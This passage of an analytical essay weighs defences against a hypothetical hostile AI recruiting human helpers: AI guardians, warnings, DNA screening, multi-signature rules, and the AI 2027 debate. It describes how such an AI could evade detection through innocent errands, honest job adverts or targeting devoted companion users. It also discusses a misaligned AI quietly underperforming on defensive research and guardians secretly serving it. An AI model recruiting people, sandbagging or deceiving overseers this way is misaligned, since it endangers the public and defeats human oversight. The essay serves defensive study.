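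These numbers are too unreliable to show that small plans are safe from leaks. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light, which makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. He also objects that the headcounts are too high, which makes people look better at it than they are. The 30,000 people are the NSA's entire staff, and if only 300 of them knew about PRISM, *q* would be a hundred times higher. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, notes that none of the three cases involved a group as small as 10 or 20 people.

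Robbins also found a calculus error in how the model treats groups that shrink over time. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed it, and the results for groups of constant size did not change. Because *φ* can never exceed 1, the formula also gives a plot involving everyone on Earth a 37 percent chance of staying secret for a year. This cap makes no practical difference for five helpers, but it is a reason not to take the model too literally.

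The model fits recruitment poorly, mainly because it assumes people know they have a secret. Hagen quotes the philosopher M Dentith's remark that someone can be part of a conspiracy without realising it. A man who rents an office for a stranger has nothing to confess and no reason to keep quiet. He may tell all his friends about his odd new client without any of them learning that an AI is involved. The story becomes useful only when it reaches someone who has heard about several similar clients.

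Some helpers will realise afterwards that something was wrong. In the company study, 6 percent of the employees who had fallen for a phishing email, for example by entering their password, reported it immediately. If five helpers each had a 6 percent chance of reporting immediately, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27 percent, more than 10,000 times the figure from Grimes's lowest estimate. But those employees had little to fear, whereas a helper who has taken money for a crime may keep quiet. A report may also come too late, because many plans need secrecy only until the job is done.

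### What would a working alarm need?

Someone would have to combine reports from guardians, banks, phone companies and job sites, because a recruiter who uses five services leaves only part of the evidence with each. This is feasible. The American system draws on nearly 180 sources, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Australia's centre has more than 40 data-sharing arrangements, and its partners can see some of the data in near real time.

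Guardians would make privacy a much bigger problem, since they read everything their owners receive. To reduce the problem, a guardian could send only a scrambled code for the phone number, payment account or address in an offer, and share the text only if, say, 20 other guardians had sent the same code. Most private messages would then stay private. The system would miss an AI that never used the same account or address twice, but opening a new account for every approach would be expensive.

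The alarm also has to be hard to fake. UNN's *"Burn" the FSB agent effectively* reports that Russian operatives made copies of the SBU's chatbot, so someone trying to report a recruiter could instead write to the recruiter's side. A hostile AI could also hide 900 real reports among 100,000 fake ones unless the system could check that each report came from a genuine guardian.

Someone must then be able to act on the reports to protect people without guardians. Phone companies can do this by blocking scam calls. Australian companies blocked 492.7 million in 2025, and customers didn't need an app to benefit. A strange but lawful job offer is harder to stop. A job site could remove the advert and a bank could hold the payment, but both would need a better reason than several guardians flagging the offer as odd.

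How fast the authorities must act depends on the AI's plan. If the AI spread its million messages over a month, about 30 reports would arrive each day, and they would have to recognise the campaign on the second day to stop it by the 46th report. If it sent them all at once, every message would go out before the first report came back. At the speed Lain and colleagues measured, about 90 of the 900 reports would arrive within five minutes. That might be soon enough to stop someone from renting an office, which takes days, but too late to stop someone from reading out a login code.

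### Which kinds of recruitment would it stop?

An alarm should work best against mass deception that reuses stories or accounts, such as calls from fake police officers or offers to money mules. Many protected people would receive the same approach, their guardians would have good reason to call it fraud, and banks and phone companies already know how to respond. Mass blackmail should be nearly as easy to detect, though its unprotected victims have more reason to keep quiet.

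Reporting could also work well inside a single workplace. Suppose an AI approached all twelve engineers who can approve a change at a power station. If each engineer were as likely to report it as the employees in the company study, the chance of at least one report would be between 61 and 95 percent. The real chance is probably lower, because a tailored approach would be harder to recognise than a phishing email. The AI could also start with one engineer, which would reduce the chance of a report to between 8 and 22 percent. But it would then have to choose well, because every further attempt would add to the risk of being reported.

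Attachment is much harder to detect from outside. A man who has talked to an AI companion for years won't report it, and no one else receives its messages asking him for a favour. If the companion asked thousands of users for the same favour, some might raise the alarm, but a careful AI would ask only the most devoted.

An alarm would help least when a hostile AI pays people to do ordinary work. If the AI posted one honest advert on a normal job site to hire someone to rent an office, every guardian in the country could read it and find nothing to report.

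## What would close the gap, or make it matter less?

Giving more people guardians can be only part of the answer, because some people will never accept one, and guardians would not catch a hostile AI's honest advert for an ordinary job. Defenders could also give everyone some weaker protection, check dangerous acts instead of screening the people who might commit them, or try to prevent hostile AI systems from arising.

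### Protection nobody has to ask for

The easiest way to widen coverage is to switch guardians on by default. In 2012, Britain began requiring employers to enrol most of their workers in a pension, and roughly nine in ten stay enrolled, although anyone can leave. People have less reason to keep a guardian, which reads their messages and doesn't come with an employer's contribution, so 90% is a hopeful guess for guardians. Even that would leave a hostile AI ten likely helpers in the example country.

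Phone companies can protect even people who refuse to use any guardian app, as the Australian companies do when they block scam calls. But they can tell only who is calling and how often, so they can't read what a companion chatbot writes in its own app or an offer on Telegram or a job site.

Default protection also has drawbacks. One flaw could expose millions of people, and an attacker could guess from a phone's model whether its owner had a guardian.

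Public subsidy would help people who want a guardian but can't afford one. If a guardian cost $10 a month, giving one to all 10 million people in the example country would cost $1.2 billion a year. Preventing ordinary fraud might justify that. Gallup's estimate of American scam losses comes to about $250 per adult per year, so a guardian costing $120 a year would pay for itself if it prevented half of those losses, even if no hostile AI ever appeared. At the price *Guardian Angels* suggests, more than $1,000 a month, the same programme would cost over $120 billion a year, so a government would have to buy something much simpler.

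The subsidy would also have to continue. When Mexican car owners had to start paying for their LoJack service, 40 percent dropped it. Even a permanent subsidy wouldn't protect people who would refuse a free guardian.

### A daughter who screens the calls

Some people who would never trust software will trust a relative. Branwen's great-aunt, who has her daughter screen her calls, has something close to a guardian without AI. Jeffreson and colleagues' interviews with former money mules suggest that people close to a recruit can also help counter recruitment, since talking to a trusted friend or relative often got the mules to stop.

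The arrangement takes up the daughter's time and blocks honest callers. Branwen found out about it only because he wanted to borrow his great-aunt's driveway during a long trip. Her voicemail was full every time he called, so as the trip approached he called the daughter in a panic. Someone who didn't know the daughter would have had to give up.

People who have guardians could also use them to protect relatives who don't. For example, a daughter could have her guardian screen her mother's calls, even if her mother never uses a chatbot.

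The people most likely to accept such help are mostly not the ones a hostile AI would recruit. It would protect older people well against callers posing as police officers, but a 19-year-old who wants to earn a quick €200 is unlikely to ask his mother to read his messages first. People with no close friends or relatives have nobody to ask. The trusted person may even be the recruiter, since four-fifths of the muling in Jeffreson and colleagues' survey began with a request from someone the mule knew.

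### A paragraph of warning

A warning is about the easiest protection to provide. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested one on 3,208 Americans. The warning explained in a few sentences that chatbots can sound confident when they are wrong, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked to an AI instructed to change their view on a political topic, usually by arguing against what they already believed. A control group had the same kind of conversation without the warning.

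The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent. In the second study, also telling some participants which side the AI would argue made no clear difference. People's general trust in AI did not fall noticeably, which is good for guardians because people who distrusted all AI would not want one.

The true effect may be somewhat smaller than 48 percent, which is an average of percentage reductions across topics and studies. On a 100-point scale, the average reduction was 2.1 points, while people without the warning moved about 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two averages weight the studies differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, so neither figure is conclusive. Participants had also read the warning just before the conversation, whereas a hostile AI might write to someone months after a public information campaign.

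Training might last longer than a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a 15-minute game called LLMimic, in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word, imitates sample answers and picks the reply that a reward system would score highest. Of the 274 participants, 141 played the game and the rest watched a video about the history of AI. Each then met an AI that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. The AI persuaded 59 percent of the video group and 48 percent of the players.

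Of the three requests, the one for money without a cause is the closest to recruitment. Of the 34 people who watched the video, 11 agreed to pay (32 percent), compared with 11 of the 42 who played the game (26 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants also knew no real money would change hands. Slightly fewer players than video watchers gave to the charity, so the game may make people more reluctant in general rather than better at spotting a bad request. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasts, and only two of their participants had never used AI.

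Taken at face value, the results imply a leak rate of about 52 percent for the warning and about 81 percent for the game. A warning that reached everyone in the example country would therefore cut the expected number of helpers from 100 to 52, which is far from enough by itself.

The warning would be more useful alongside guardians. Suppose 98 percent of people have perfect guardians and the other 2 percent have only the warning. The warning then lowers the expected number of helpers from 2 to about 1. The chance of success falls from 5 percent to 0.4 percent for a plan that needs five helpers, but only from 86 percent to 65 percent for a plan that needs one.

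### Do protected beliefs mean protected actions?

These calculations assume that the warning is as effective at preventing actions as at preventing changes of opinion, which is doubtful. In one study, Orchinik and Rand asked participants to choose which of two organisations should get $100, but they averaged that choice with the answers to four attitude questions, so their result is weak evidence about behaviour.

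Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments are a reason for pessimism because the AI won most of its extra signatures from people who already agreed. A supporter of nuclear disarmament who learns that the chatbot is one-sided still supports disarmament and may well sign.

Researchers could easily test this by repeating the petition experiment, showing half the participants Orchinik and Rand's warning, and counting the signatures. Even if the warning worked, it would not help much with paid work, because a freelancer who reads a truthful job offer isn't being misled about anything the warning covers.

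### Checking the act instead of the person

Checks on the act itself, such as a bank's holds on suspicious payments, can stop willing helpers as well as deceived ones. They require deciding only whether the act should go ahead, while a guardian has to judge whether somebody is manipulating its user. They also cover people who refuse guardians, because the bank applies them to every customer. Job sites could do something similar with screening rules like the ones Mehta and Deshkumar tried on RentAHuman.

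Synthetic DNA is a good test of this approach because the United States has just tightened its rules. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, and experts worry that someone could use it to make a dangerous virus. A hostile AI without its own laboratory would probably need a human helper to order the DNA.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that makes DNA screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. Its main rules appear in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Recipients must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and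 Technology has tested, and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New ones must block any job that an approved screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and its eligibility for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault. All this takes full effect in October 2027.

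The policy's biggest weakness is that it doesn't apply to private buyers. A company, a privately funded laboratory or an individual can still use a supplier that screens nothing. Some suppliers may screen everyone for convenience, but NTI points out that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to private buyers. Until one passes, a future president can also revise the policy.

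*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, gives other experts' objections. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that buyers could spread purchases over several suppliers so that none notices anything wrong. A plan divided into innocent errands exploits the same weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover machines that laboratories already own. Manufacturers may offer to buy those back but don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to carry it out.

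*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may start screening even without a treaty, to keep access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening.

DNA suppliers also have a coverage gap. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Attackers should also be unable to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through, which is the same advantage that hidden guardians have over visible ones.

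Some arithmetic shows how much that last goal matters. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen, and nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen succeeds every time, and a hostile AI could send every helper to the same one. If the attacker has to guess, he succeeds with 28 percent of orders. But if a refusal has no consequences, he can try five suppliers and have an 81 percent chance that at least one fills the order. Hiding which suppliers don't screen therefore helps only if somebody investigates refused orders. The new American rule that screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI may matter as much as the screening.

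### Making a plan need more helpers

An organisation can also change its rules so that an attacker needs more helpers. If any one of a power station's twelve engineers can approve a change, a hostile AI needs to recruit only one, but if the station requires two signatures, the AI needs to recruit two.

| Signatures required | Each engineer has a 1% chance of giving in | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
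| 1 | 11% | 72% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 11% |

*Illustrative: the chance that the AI recruits enough of twelve engineers, if each one's decision is independent and none has a guardian.*

If each engineer has a 1 percent chance of giving in, guardians that stop nine in ten otherwise successful approaches would leave a risk of 1.2 percent. Requiring a second signature would reduce the risk further than the guardians would. If weeks of tailored effort raise each engineer's chance to 10 percent, the risk would be 11 percent with guardians and 34 percent with a second signature. In that case, using both would reduce it to 0.6 percent.

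Engineers who work together are not really independent. One who has given in can assure a colleague that the request is routine, and a tired colleague may sign without reading it. A second signature also slows work, which could be dangerous in an emergency. But requiring one takes no new technology, and guardians for a dozen people are affordable even at $1,000 a month each, which comes to $144,000 a year for the station.

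The same approach fails for acts that look ordinary. Many people rent offices every day, and almost none of them are working for a hostile AI. A landlord who investigated every tenant would annoy many honest people and might still learn nothing, since a helper may not know who they are working for. Even for DNA, where the danger is much clearer, Esvelt expects the new policy to create a lot of extra work for biosafety officers. Checking an act is most worthwhile when few people need to do it and it could cause enormous harm.

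### Armour for the sheep, or fewer wolves

Guardians, warnings and checks do not target the hostile AI itself. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin mostly favours this approach, wanting defence to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. He argues that hunting down every threat would take a single dominant power that watches everyone. That is unworkable in a world of rival states, and a powerful AI could take over such a system and turn it against people.

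Many of the defences Buterin proposes would also protect people without guardians. He guesses that better ventilation and air filtering could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate infection alerts by a factor of 3, and a modest improvement in people's immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A measles patient who would otherwise have infected 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, so outbreaks would die out. These estimates are rough, and most buildings don't have the technology. But if Buterin is even partly right, a helper who released a virus would do far less damage, so failing to stop every helper would matter less.

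Kokotajlo agrees that armour is preferable when there is a choice. But he points out that people deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar. The world might survive if some weaker AI systems were misaligned, but the most powerful ones at any given time must be aligned.

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less than it may seem. Buterin also supports alignment research, and he thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware may be the best way to slow dangerous AI. Kokotajlo accepts that defensive technology has better prospects if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive. Neither thinks the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned.

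They disagree more sharply about who would build the guardians. In the bleaker ending of AI 2027, the leading company, OpenBrain, wrongly believes it has solved alignment, and nobody else learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. A guardian in that world might secretly serve the hostile AI. If so, giving guardians to more people would help the hostile AI by putting its agent on more phones.

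Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write an alternative scenario, but predicted it would run into trouble because nobody would be able to build the analyzers until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. He rejects Buterin's fallback of protecting only the direct decision makers for a similar reason. The only company with AI strong enough to compete is DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, but its AI is misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust its product anyway.

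Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superhuman AI, raised a similar doubt under Kokotajlo's post. If defensive AI can be expected to stay ahead, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it before the problem appeared? His question still had no good answer in mid-2026, when Branwen knew of no acceptable guardian on the market. Late defences are still worth having against ordinary fraud, which will continue, but they are worth much less against a plan that has to succeed only once.

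### Could defenders catch up?

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher in the same discussion, is more hopeful. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AI systems would lose if they were six months behind the misaligned ones. Davidson replies that the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years to build, so a six-month delay seems tolerable. He also thinks Buterin's argument should make people much happier about a world in which only one lab solves alignment, and sees it as a reason not to merge the labs into a single project.

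His reply is more convincing about factories and drones than about recruitment. An AI doesn't need a factory to recruit three people to rent offices, and six months is plenty of time to find them.

Davidson also doubts that a misaligned AI could quietly neglect defensive research. Its developers could ask it for the 50 most promising projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the developers could train the AI to stop holding back.

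Kokotajlo thinks the AI would get away with it. He says OpenAI could be doing far more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but its failure to do so doesn't prove bad intent, and its critics have never agreed widely enough to force a change. Suspicious employees at OpenBrain would be in the same position as those critics. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, objected that a company's whole staff has much more power over its AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to go to that much trouble.

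Kokotajlo's strongest point is that guardians depend on alignment. Unless someone can make an AI reliably loyal, there will be no reliable guardians, however many people want one.

Aligning the strongest AI systems would not remove the need for protection, though. *Guardian Angels* notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have historically been 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones. A criminal gang could use an open-weight model to look for helpers even if every leading lab had solved alignment. Aligned systems could help the police catch the gang, but a plan that needs only one helper may succeed before they do.

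### What compulsory coverage would cost

Voluntary coverage can't reach everyone because some people don't want a guardian, even a free one. About a fifth of American adults don't use chatbots and say they are not at all likely to start within a year. If half of them accepted a guardian that came with their phone, about a tenth of adults would still lack one. Would-be helpers may be heavily overrepresented in that tenth.

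A law requiring guardians could reduce the number of people without protection, but it may work less well than Europe's requirement for immobilisers in new cars. Few drivers had any reason to disable their immobilisers, whereas someone who resents a guardian can use an old phone or ignore the warnings.

In the example country, a law forcing guardians on people who refuse them would bring only a modest gain for such an intrusive measure. Suppose that 90 of the 100 would-be helpers accept a guardian with a 1 percent leak rate and the other ten refuse one. The AI gains 10.9 helpers on average. If the law then forces guardians on those ten, and half of them ignore the advice, the average falls to 5.9. The chance that a five-helper plan succeeds falls from 98 percent to 70 percent.

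The law would achieve more if guardians could block their users' actions or report users to the police. But then guardians would no longer be loyal to their users, who would have good reason to hide things from them. *Guardian Angels* treats that loyalty as a principle a guardian must never compromise, even for the sake of "social harmony".

Compulsory guardians would also read everyone's private messages, including those of journalists and opposition politicians. Branwen warns that American law gives very weak privacy protection to data held by an outside company, and that hackers have exploited the system by forging legal requests. End-to-end encryption could reduce this danger, but not if the law also required guardians to report what they read.

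Central control would also be a security risk. Whoever decides what every guardian flags can influence what the whole country distrusts. A single compulsory system would be an excellent target for a hostile AI trying to prevent people from resisting it.

Requiring people to use a guardian is much easier to justify when the requirement comes with a particular job. A power station can require guardians on its engineers' work accounts without touching their private messages, and an engineer who objects can work elsewhere. The DNA policy is similar, since a laboratory that dislikes the rules can turn down federal money. Parents can also insist on a guardian for a 14-year-old, which would help where recruiters target teenagers, as they do in Ukraine. But a recruiter can still write to the engineer's private account, and no employer can require a guardian for everyone who might rent an office for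 a stranger.
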